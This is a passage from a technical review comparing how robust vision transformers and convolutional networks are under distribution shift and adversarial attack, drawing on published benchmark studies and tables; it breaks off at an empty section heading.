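| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

The cosine schedule improved results slightly, but AdamW made them worse on every test, so the augmentation experiments used SGD again. RandAug with Mixup gave the most robust ResNet, though with somewhat lower clean accuracy. The full DeiT recipe was clearly worse for the ResNet than this combination.

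Bai and colleagues call the ImageNet-C figures mCE, but they are probably plain average error rates, not scaled by AlexNet's errors. Their score of 57.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50 is far below the 76.7 that Paul and Chen reported but close to the 58% average error implied by Taori and colleagues' results. The difference in scaling does not affect comparisons within the table.

When the ResNet is trained with its usual recipe, DeiT-S leads it by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet. With the ResNet's best recipe, the leads are 5.9, 4.3 and 2.2 points. The better recipe removed more than half of the lead on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues understated its effect when they concluded that the recipe was not the key to the difference. It removed the smallest share of the lead on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet is at a disadvantage because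 the images were selected for being misclassified by ResNets.

The result was similar for a smaller pair, DeiT-Mini with about 10 million parameters and ResNet-18 with about 12 million. DeiT-S also did better than a ResNet-101 that had about 45 million parameters and was trained with the DeiT recipe. The margins were 3.4 points on ImageNet-A, 1.2 on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on Stylized-ImageNet.

### Distillation and a hybrid model

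Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer the transformer's robustness to the ResNet by distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 trained with DeiT-S as its teacher reached 76.7% accuracy on clean images, matching the teacher, but only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, where the teacher reached 12.2%. When they reversed the roles, the DeiT-S student reached 10.9% on ImageNet-A, against 4.5% for its ResNet teacher. The pattern was the same on the other two test sets.

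Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs only on training images, so the two networks can still respond differently to stylised images. Here, the response depended mainly on the student's architecture. A little robustness did transfer, as the ResNet's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 8.2% without a teacher to 9.8% with one, closing a third of the gap to DeiT-S's 13.0%.

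The hybrid model is less convincing evidence for self-attention. Bai and colleagues fed features from a late block of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, for a total of about 21 million parameters. The hybrid beat a ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but was less robust than DeiT-S. They took these results as evidence that the "self-attention-like" architecture is essential. However, this ResNet-50 was trained with the DeiT recipe, which does not suit it. If the ResNet-50's scores were those in the table above, the hybrid scored about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet, slightly below the 6.3% and 10.8% of the ResNet with its best recipe.

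### Adversarial attacks and the effect of GELU

Bai and colleagues found that the activation function explained the whole gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 in robustness to adversarial perturbations. They adversarially trained both models, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. Under a 100-step attack of the same strength, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 32.3%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, the activation function used in the transformer, raised its accuracy to 40.3%. Under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, the same change raised it from 26.4% to 35.5%, again matching DeiT-S. The slope of ReLU jumps at zero, and earlier work had found that this lack of smoothness weakens adversarial training.

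The training recipe explained the gap under a different attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet 19.7%, but training the ResNet with CutMix alone raised its score to 49.1%, because CutMix had exposed it to images with foreign patches in them.

In their tests on shifted images, Bai and colleagues varied only the training schedule, optimiser and augmentation. They did not test a ResNet with GELU, LayerNorm or a patchify stem on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C or Stylized-ImageNet. Their comparison can therefore show that the transformer design as a whole is more robust than a ResNet, but not that self-attention is the cause. The later Robust-ResNet experiments addressed that question by giving ResNets several features of the transformer design. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still summarises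 Bai and colleagues' result as attributing robustness under shift mainly to self-attention.

### Longer training and the choice of ResNet

Training for 100 epochs is standard for ResNets but short for transformers, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeiT's default 300-epoch recipe for both families and included larger models.

| Model, 300 epochs | Clean | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
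|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

DeiT-S gained more from the longer training than ResNet-50 did, so the two no longer have the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues considered it unfair to compare them and preferred ResNet-101, which roughly matches DeiT-S on clean images but has twice as many parameters. The choice of ResNet matters most on ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.4 points and ResNet-101 by only 1.6. On ImageNet-C its lead shrinks from 7.5 to 3.0 points, and on Stylized-ImageNet from 5.6 to 3.2.

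ResNet-101 is a better match than ResNet-50 for testing whether DeiT-S is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts, although it is 0.3 points more accurate than DeiT-S. ResNet-50 is the right comparison for someone with room for about 25 million parameters, because higher clean accuracy is part of what the transformer offers at that size. Linear interpolation between the two ResNets gives a network with DeiT-S's clean accuracy about 16.3% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 46.4% error on ImageNet-C and 11.6% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S is better by 2.9, 3.6 and 3.5 points, respectively. A line through two models is only a rough baseline, but it suggests a real, modest advantage.

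The results for the largest pair are consistent with this. DeiT-B has slightly lower clean accuracy than ResNet-200 but still leads by 4.1 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-C and 4.3 on Stylized-ImageNet.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of capacity

Bai and colleagues matched DeiT-S and ResNet-50 by number of parameters, which is a weaker control than it seems because models with similar parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, give the example of two large ViTs that differ in patch size. ViT-L/32 has about 307 million parameters and ViT-L/16 about 305 million, but processing one image takes about 15 billion operations (15 GFLOPs) in ViT-L/32 and about 61 billion in ViT-L/16.

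The difference arises because a ViT applies the same weights to every token, so its compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters. A 224×224 image has 49 patches of 32×32 pixels or 196 patches of 16×16, plus a class token. At roughly one multiplication per parameter per token, ViT-L/32 needs 307 million × 50, or 15 billion multiplications, and ViT-L/16 needs 305 million × 197, or 60 billion. Equal parameter counts do not imply equal compute across families either, because a convolutional network also reuses its weights at every position, and the number of positions changes from layer to layer.

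Models with more parameters are not always better. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 is less accurate and less robust than ViT-B/32, which has under a third of its parameters. Among convolutional networks, the newer ConvNeXt-B, with 88 million parameters, is more accurate than BiT-152x4, with 936 million, on clean images and usually on shifted ones. Pinto and colleagues also tried two theoretical measures of complexity computed from the weights, but neither could be used to compare model families because the scores for BiT networks were on a completely different scale from the others.

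### One shared recipe or each model's best

Pinto and colleagues objected to Bai and colleagues' shared 100-epoch setup because it made DeiT perform well below its potential. A practitioner choosing a model would train it properly, so a comparison of weakened models is little help in making that choice. Pinto and colleagues instead compared published models, each trained with its standard recipe.

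Bai and colleagues' paper already contained a partial reply. Its search for the ResNet's best recipe addresses the worry that DeiT's recipe handicaps the ResNet, and its 300-epoch runs address the worry that short training handicaps DeiT, but no single comparison addresses both. The ResNets in the 300-epoch runs used DeiT's recipe, although the 100-epoch tests had shown that this recipe was not the best for a ResNet. The ResNet-50 reached 78.1% clean accuracy in those runs, while the published ResNet-50 in a 2025 benchmark, described below, reaches 80.2%, slightly above DeiT-S after 300 epochs. This higher clean accuracy does not show whether the better-trained ResNet-50 would also close the gap under shift.

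A shared recipe may suit one architecture better than the other. In the adversarial experiments, training DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong augmentation lowered its clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its accuracy under attack by 8.4 points, while the ResNet's training collapsed with AdamW. Rahman and Lee used Adam for the transformers and convolutional networks that they trained themselves, with an initial learning rate of 0.01, which is 20 times the initial rate that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S. Giving each model its best recipe avoids this problem, but then a difference in robustness may come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

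The dilemma is less severe when one recipe suits both architectures. Pinto and colleagues compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design and training closely follow those of transformers, with Swin, a transformer that computes attention within windows of the image. The versions below were trained on ImageNet alone and have 88 million and 87 million parameters. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

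| Model | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.8 | 51.7 | 38.3 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 72.1 | 34.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |

The convolutional network does better on every test, and its lead on drawings and renditions is larger than its small lead on clean images would suggest. Pinto and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion from so few models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any transformer is more robust than any convolutional network once size and recipe match. Bai and colleagues' finding may be specific to ResNets, whose design dates from 2015.

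Test image preprocessing is also part of the recipe. Pinto and colleagues first used the standard preprocessing for all models, resizing each image to 256×256 pixels and cropping the central 224×224. When they switched to the preprocessing recommended for each model, BiT-152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images. The small BiT-50x1 rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, overtaking ViT-B/16, which scored 23.3%. The transformers' scores hardly changed.

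Differences in image preprocessing may partly explain the conflicting BiT results of 2021. Pinto and colleagues found that BiT-101x3 had a clean accuracy of 78.2% with standard preprocessing and 84.2% with the recommended preprocessing. Paul and Chen had reported about 79% for the same network, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues had reported 84.5%, so these two groups may have prepared their images differently.

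### Matched comparisons since 2025

Later comparisons mostly use published models, so they match model size and training data more closely than training recipe. The most informative is *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), which uses an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and add one of 14 shifts in gradual steps. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as snow or fog. The main score is Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better. The following models were all trained on ImageNet alone.

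| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, older recipe | 87 | 76.8% | 0.926 |
| DeiT-B | 87 | 81.8% | 0.746 |
| DeiT-3-B | 87 | 83.7% | 0.610 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 81.7% | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 83.8% | 0.686 |

The top three rows show nearly the same architecture trained with three recipes. Their scores vary more than the scores of any transformer and convolutional network with similar clean accuracy differ. The ViT is less robust than both convolutional networks when trained with the older recipe and more robust than both when trained with the newest, so a study that used only one of these ViTs could have reached either conclusion, depending on the recipe.

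Even DeiT-3's lead over ConvNeXt depends on the metric. On generated images without shift, ConvNeXt-B classified 93% correctly and DeiT-3-B 91%, and at the strongest shift both classified 79% correctly. ConvNeXt therefore lost more accuracy, but in these rounded figures it was never less accurate than DeiT-3. When Dünkel and colleagues used a fitted line to correct for unshifted accuracy, ConvNeXt did better than DeiT-3. VMamba, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer with self-attention, had the lowest relative error in this size group, 0.574.

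The same study also tested whether larger models are more robust. Within the DeiT-3 family, relative error fell from 0.747 for the small model to about 0.58 for the huge one. But when clean accuracy was held constant, the correlation between model size and accuracy under shift was slightly negative, at −0.36, so the larger models did better because they were more accurate in general. This supports comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-101, since the ResNet's extra parameters probably gave it little robustness beyond their effect on clean accuracy.

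Other recent comparisons give mixed results:

- *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models on objects reduced to fragments. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and ViTs 31.2%, which is not a significant difference.
- *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared ViTs and ResNets that OpenAI had trained on the same pairs of images and captions. The ViTs were much more robust, but they were also much more accurate on clean images, so the comparison does not show an advantage beyond accuracy.
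- *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that three transformers were more robust than the convolutional networks it tested, and that parameter count did not correlate with robustness. It also notes that EfficientNet, a convolutional network, can achieve comparable robustness.

None of these studies repeats Bai and colleagues' test with a separate search for each architecture's best recipe at full training length. The evidence that transformers are more robust at equal clean accuracy therefore still comes largely from the 2021 comparison with ResNets, and the ConvNeXt results suggest that this advantage does not extend to newer convolutional networks.

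### Width, depth and number of heads

Two ViTs of the same size can also differ in shape. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) evaluated 3,000 ViTs on eight robustness datasets. Because training each model separately would have taken too much compute, they trained three large networks once each and extracted 1,000 smaller ones from each, reusing the trained weights. Models from the same large network therefore share a training recipe and training data. Extracting models this way may favour some shapes over others, though Ho and colleagues cite evidence that extracted models perform about as well as separately trained ones.

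Shape made a considerable difference to accuracy under shift. Within a group of models, clean accuracy varied by only 1.4 points on average, whereas accuracy under shift varied by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.9 on one dataset. Parameter count predicted little of this variation. Its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with accuracy under shift was 0.36, so the larger of two models was more accurate in about 68% of pairs, leaving ties aside. Compute was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.35. These figures come from models within a limited range of sizes, so they do not rule out a stronger effect over a wider range.

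The best architectural predictor was width, the length of the vector that represents each patch. In one example, widening ViT-B/32 from 768 to 840 values per patch raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.6% to 48.3%. ViT-L/32, with three times the parameters of the widened model, reached only 44.3%. The example needs confirmation, because Ho and colleagues list exactly the same score, 48.28%, for a widened Swin with half the parameters.

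Depth correlated weakly with accuracy under shift (0.19), and the number of attention heads barely correlated with it (0.07). In these models, the queries, keys and values grow with the number of heads, so adding heads enlarges the attention layers, and this did little for robustness. All 3,000 models have self-attention, however, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of removing it.

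## Replacing self-attention while keeping the rest of the design

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested which parts of the transformer design make it robust. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, they gave convolutional networks several transformer features other than attention and measured how much robustness the networks gained. The resulting networks, called Robust-ResNets, did at least as well as DeiT-S on four sets of shifted images. Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie also worked on the 2021 comparison that had attributed transformers' robustness to their "self-attention-like" architecture, so the later paper in effect revises the earlier explanation.

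### Convolutional networks at the scale of DeiT-S

Wang and colleagues started from a ResNet with depth-wise convolution, in which each channel has its own filter. The 3×3 layer then only moves information between positions, and the 1×1 convolutions combine channels. Because depth-wise convolution needs much less computation than ordinary convolution, they widened the network's four stages from 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels to 96, 192, 384 and 768. They then adjusted the number of blocks until the compute was close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations per image.

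The experiments covered four versions of the block. ResNet-DW keeps the usual layout, which reduces the channels inside the block. ResNet-Inverted-DW expands them fourfold instead. The "Up" version of the inverted block moves the depth-wise convolution earlier, to the position ConvNeXt uses, and the "Down" version moves it later.

All models of this size used DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, so differences between them should come from architecture. The recipe may still suit the transformer better, since Bai and colleagues found that it was not the best recipe for a ResNet-50. The following figures are percentages, and higher is better except for ImageNet-C, where they are errors.

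| Model | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| with 4-pixel patches | 79.6 | 11.4 | 51.2 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| with 8-pixel patches | 79.9 | 12.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 30.1 |
| with 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
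| with 16-pixel patches and 11×11 kernels | 79.0 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 32.4 |
| with both, and fewer activation and normalisation layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

Even without the transformer's design features, ResNet-DW matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-Sketch and came within 0.6 points of it on ImageNet-R, at almost the same clean accuracy. DeiT-S therefore had almost no advantage on those two sets that attention could explain. It had a clear lead only on Stylized-ImageNet (5.6 points) and ImageNet-C (7.3 points).

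### The patchify stem

The largest gains came from replacing the ResNet's first layers with a patchify stem. Wang and colleagues tested patches of 4, 8 and 16 pixels, changing the later layers to keep the final grid at 7×7 and adding blocks to keep the compute constant. Patches of 4 pixels helped little and made every version of the network slightly worse on ImageNet-R. Patches of 16 pixels improved every version on all four sets. With that change alone, and still with 3×3 kernels, ResNet-DW scored higher than DeiT-S on every set except ImageNet-C.

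The large patches lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the version. This makes the robustness gain more convincing, since less accurate networks normally do worse on shifted images too.

But a patchify stem both replaces overlapping windows with a single linear step and makes the following layers work on a coarser grid, which with 16-pixel patches has 14×14 positions instead of 56×56. Wang and colleagues also tested a stem that produces the same coarse grid from overlapping windows, using four 3×3 convolutions that each halve the resolution. The next table gives each stem's improvement over the ordinary one, in percentage points.

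| Version | Stylized-ImageNet, patchify stem | Stylized-ImageNet, convolutional stem | ImageNet-C, patchify stem | ImageNet-C, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Inverted | 6.6 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Up | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Down | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

The conclusion that the convolutional stem did little for robustness holds for ImageNet-C, but on Stylized-ImageNet the stem produced nearly the whole gain. The improvement on stylised images therefore seems to come from the coarser grid or the extra blocks that go with it, while the improvement on corrupted images depends on the large linear patches.

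### Larger kernels and fewer layers

To imitate the long range of attention, Wang and colleagues enlarged the depth-wise kernels from 3×3 to sizes between 5×5 and 13×13. Larger kernels generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, but the gains levelled off at the largest sizes. Going from 3×3 to 13×13 usually added only 0.3 billion operations because the convolution is depth-wise. In an ordinary ResNet-50, going from 3×3 to just 5×5 would raise the total from 4.1 to 7.4 billion. In the Inverted version, however, the 13×13 kernel added 1.4 billion operations and training became unstable at 11×11, so its final form has 7×7 kernels.

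Large kernels gave mixed results in models that already used 16-pixel patches. For ResNet-DW, 11×11 kernels improved all four scores and recovered part of the lost clean accuracy. In the Down version, they raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 16.2% to 18.9% but lowered it by about one point on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

The last change concerned activation and normalisation layers. A ResNet block has three of each, one after every convolution, whereas a transformer block has fewer. Wang and colleagues kept one of each and found that its position mattered a great deal. In the Up version, keeping the activation after the second convolution gave 80.1% clean accuracy, but keeping it after the first gave 67.8%. The best arrangement had the activation after the convolution that expands the channels and the normalisation after the first convolution. (Two rows of results in this experiment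 are identical for the Inverted and Up versions, which looks like a copying error.)

Removing these layers had little effect on ResNet-DW once it had large patches and kernels. The drop from 18.8% to 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.6 points between training runs of the finished network. The Up version improved from 17.2% to 20.2%. With all three changes, it was the most robust network of this size, ahead of DeiT-S by 4.0 points on Stylized-ImageNet, 1.9 on ImageNet-C, 6.8 on ImageNet-R and 6.1 on ImageNet-Sketch.

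### Distillation and larger networks

Wang and colleagues also repeated Bai and colleagues' distillation experiment, with DeiT-S as the teacher and their own networks as students. Distillation made little difference to the students' robustness. The unmodified ResNet-DW scored 10.2% on Stylized-ImageNet, slightly less than without a teacher. The Robust-ResNet version scored 20.1%, above the teacher's 16.2%, but it had averaged 19.2% without a teacher. As before, a student's robustness depended mainly on its own architecture, but the student did not need attention to be robust.

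Three of the four designs also beat DeiT-B on all four sets when scaled up to its compute of about 17 billion operations. The Up version reached 23.1% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 19.6% for DeiT-B, although their clean accuracy was nearly equal (81.9% and 81.8%). The enlarged ResNet-DW was slightly worse than DeiT-B on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C. These larger networks used ConvNeXt's training recipe rather than DeiT's, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the smaller networks.

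### Choosing the design on the test sets

Wang and colleagues chose patch size, kernel size and layer positions by comparing scores on four test sets, then used the same test sets to compare the finished networks with DeiT-S. They tried about fifty modifications, counting all versions. DeiT-S had no such search, although Ho and colleagues later found that changing a transformer's width can also improve its robustness considerably. Both the reuse of the test sets and the unequal search can exaggerate the convolutional networks' lead.

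One is luck. If five variants are equally good and training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the top-scoring variant will on average appear 0.7 points better than it is. Training the chosen network again should remove this advantage. Over three runs with different random seeds, the four Robust-ResNets averaged between 19.2% and 19.8% on Stylized-ImageNet, about the same as their original scores of 18.6% to 20.2%.

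The chosen design may also suit these four test sets better than others, and new seeds cannot correct for that. ImageNet-A, which played no part in the published search, offers a partial check. DeiT-S scored 19.9% there, while the Robust-ResNets scored between 11.8% and 14.0%, closing at most about half of the gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50, which scored 7.0%. Wang and colleagues suggested that small objects in ImageNet-A were the reason, and with images of 320×320 pixels the best Robust-ResNet came within 1.3 points of DeiT-S. ImageNet-A's images were also chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, which may put networks that still resemble a ResNet at a disadvantage. Even with these caveats, the transformer clearly won only on ImageNet-A, the one set outside the search.

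The selection cannot explain ResNet-DW's gain from 10.6% to 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, which is more than ten times the variation between runs. It could explain part of the final 2.4-point lead over DeiT-S.

ConvNeXt provides evidence independent of this search, because its designers aimed for clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the smallest version, ConvNeXt-T, reached 18.9% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet and 47.2% on ImageNet-R, with 41.6% error on ImageNet-C. It beat DeiT-S on all four sets, though its clean accuracy was also 2.3 points higher. Swin-T, which does use attention, had 81.4% clean accuracy but did worse than DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet (15.5%), ImageNet-C (48.4% error) and ImageNet-R (41.3%). Self-attention is therefore not sufficient for DeiT's robustness either. Swin restricts attention to windows and starts from patches of 4 pixels, and the stem experiments suggest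 that these small patches may partly explain its weaker robustness.

### ConvNeXt and Swin after larger pretraining

Pinto and colleagues also compared versions of ConvNeXt and Swin pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with the original ViT. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 |
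|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 75.4 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 74.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 76.8 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 74.3 |

ConvNeXt-B did better than Swin-B on every set, but it was also 0.8 points more accurate on clean images. Interpolating between Swin-B and Swin-L suggests that a Swin model with ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy would score about 56.9% on ImageNet-A, 63.0% on ImageNet-R, 47.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 76.1% on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt-B is 4.3 points below this estimate on ImageNet-A and within a point of it on the other sets. These rough figures provide little evidence that either design is more robust, except perhaps Swin on ImageNet-A. The large models' results are consistent with that exception, since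 Swin-L led on ImageNet-A despite lower clean accuracy.

Pinto and colleagues also found no clear winner. They suggested that features ConvNeXt took from transformers, such as GELU and LayerNorm, might have closed the gap without attention, but they considered this speculative because the models differ in too many design choices.

### Swapping the mixer within a shared template

A MetaFormer is a transformer-style block that keeps the feed-forward network, normalisation and residual connections but allows any token mixer, such as convolution, attention or pooling. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) tested the robustness of two such models. ConvFormer uses convolution throughout, while CAFormer uses convolution in its early stages and self-attention in its later ones. Comparing these two models comes closer to replacing attention alone than comparing a ResNet with a ViT does, although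 CAFormer is only partly an attention model. The robustness tests focus on these two mixers rather than average pooling, which would be a more drastic replacement.

CAFormer-B36, which uses attention, reached 48.5% on ImageNet-A. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) lists 40.1% for ConvFormer-B36, which uses convolution instead and has almost the same number of parameters (100 million, against 99 million). This suggests that attention helped, but a lead of only about one point in clean accuracy could produce the whole difference, given how steeply Taori and colleagues found ImageNet-A accuracy to rise with clean accuracy.

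Newer convolutional models have caught up on some of these tests. The 2026 paper replaces activation functions with polynomial operations. One of its convolutional networks, with 57 million parameters, had a corruption error of 42.5 on ImageNet-C, against 42.6 for CAFormer-B36. A smaller one, with 40 million, scored 42.8% on ImageNet-A, above ConvFormer-B36 but well below CAFormer-B36. The paper reports that its attention-based networks gained most on unusual images, so attention still has an advantage on this kind of test.

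### MLP-Mixer

The MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a small feed-forward network that runs across positions. Like attention, this network can combine information from the whole image in one layer, but its weights stay the same for every image. If global mixing alone makes a network robust, an MLP-Mixer should be about as robust as a ViT.

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested two Mixers, four convolutional networks and fourteen transformers on ImageNet-C, at severity levels 2 and 5 only. They concluded that Mixers resemble convolutional networks in robustness, and the base-sized Mixer and ResNet-50 did have the same average error, 65.5%. But the Mixer's clean accuracy was 72.5% and the ResNet's was 76.0%, so corruption reduced the Mixer's accuracy less. Among models with about 72% clean accuracy, the average error was 68.8% for GoogLeNet (an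 older convolutional network), 65.5% for the Mixer and 60.1% for the smallest DeiT.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reached a seemingly different conclusion, that both ViTs and Mixers tend to handle corruptions better than convolutional networks of comparable clean accuracy. The two results are consistent after accounting for clean accuracy, since both then rank the Mixer above convolutional networks. The small DeiT's lower error might come from attention weights that adapt to the image, or equally from DeiT's heavy augmentation, because Morrison and colleagues used published models with different training.

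### State-space models

Since 2024, vision state-space models have offered another replacement. They process the patches as a sequence and carry information along in a hidden state. With $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $y_t$ for the output, each step computes

$$h_t=\bar{A}h_{t-1}+\bar{B}x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

The matrix Ā determines how much of the earlier state the layer keeps, B̄ determines how the new patch is added to the state, and C determines what the layer outputs from it. VMamba, the model that most robustness studies use, scans the image in four directions and computes several of these parameters from the input. Information from any patch can therefore reach any other, with weights that depend on the image. Unlike attention, however, the model does not compute a score for each pair of patches.

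Du, Li and Xu (2024) compared VMamba with several transformers in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 27.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 21.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 35.4 | 49.4 | 35.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 40.2 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.8 | 44.6 | 36.7 |

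VMamba-B was slightly less accurate than Swin-B on clean images but clearly better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-A, VMamba's 5.8-point lead at the smallest size disappeared at the base size. DeiT-B did almost as well as VMamba-B on ImageNet-C despite its lower clean accuracy, so a comparison with Swin alone understates transformers' robustness to corruptions.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) included ConvNeXt in its comparison. ConvNeXt-B and VMamba-B had nearly the same clean accuracy, 83.75% and 83.76%. VMamba-B had a corruption error of 53.8 and ConvNeXt-B 56.9, on a scale where ResNet-50's is 100. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, the two differed by less than one point. Swin-B, with 83.1% clean accuracy, had a corruption error of 65.0 and was worse than ResNet-50 on pixelated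 and JPEG-compressed images.

Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. For Swin-B on ImageNet-A, Malik and colleagues report 18.0% and Du and colleagues report 36.0%. This may be because one group let the models choose among all 1,000 classes and the other among only the 200 that occur in the set. Within each study, though, a model without self-attention equals or beats Swin on most shifts. VMamba's low relative error in Dünkel and colleagues' benchmark is consistent with this.

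### What a successful replacement implies

If a convolutional network is as robust as a ViT, attention is not necessary for that degree of robustness. It does not follow that attention contributes nothing inside the ViT, because different components can produce the same benefit. Wang and colleagues' results on Stylized-ImageNet illustrate the gap in the argument:

| Token mixer | Ordinary ResNet stem | 16-pixel patchify stem |
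|---|---|---|
| 3×3 depth-wise convolution (ResNet-DW) | 10.6% | 17.0% |
| Self-attention (DeiT-S) | no result | 16.2% |

The comparison lacks a transformer with an ordinary ResNet stem. If that model scored about 10%, the patchify stem would explain the robustness of both the transformer and the convolutional network. If it scored about 16%, attention and the patchify stem would be alternative ways to reach the same robustness, and attention would matter a great deal in a network without large patches. The ResNet-DW results fit both possibilities. The two rows also differ in more than the mixer, since ResNet-DW keeps batch normalisation, ReLU and a shrinking grid.

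Replacing attention tests only the properties that the replacement lacks. VMamba's mixing is global and depends on the image, as in attention, but it doesn't compute scores between pairs of patches. Its success therefore counts against explanations that require pairwise scores, but not against those based on global or image-dependent mixing. The Robust-ResNets are better evidence that mixing need not depend on the image, because convolution applies the same weights to every image.

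They are weaker evidence about range, because an 11×11 kernel in the middle of a 14×14 grid covers 121 of the 196 positions, not far from the reach of attention. The network with 16-pixel patches and 3×3 kernels is a better test of whether a single layer has to reach across the image. It lost only 1.8 points on each of Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C compared with the 11×11 version.

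## Testing whether a global receptive field explains it

According to this explanation, local damage to an image affects a ViT less than a convolutional network because attention can combine information from distant patches as early as the first block. Suppose a branch hides a dog's head in a photograph. In a network of 3×3 convolutions, the early units at that spot receive only pixels of the branch, and information about the legs and tail arrives many layers later. In a ViT, the patch at that spot can already use information from the legs and tail in the first block.

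This reasoning applies only when part of the image is undamaged. An occluding object leaves the other patches unchanged, but fog, noise and the repainting in Stylized-ImageNet alter every patch. Attention might still help by averaging over many damaged patches, but that is the smoothing explanation. Occlusion is therefore the most favourable test for a global receptive field, and doing well on it would not by itself explain the ViTs' lead on the usual test sets.

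### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

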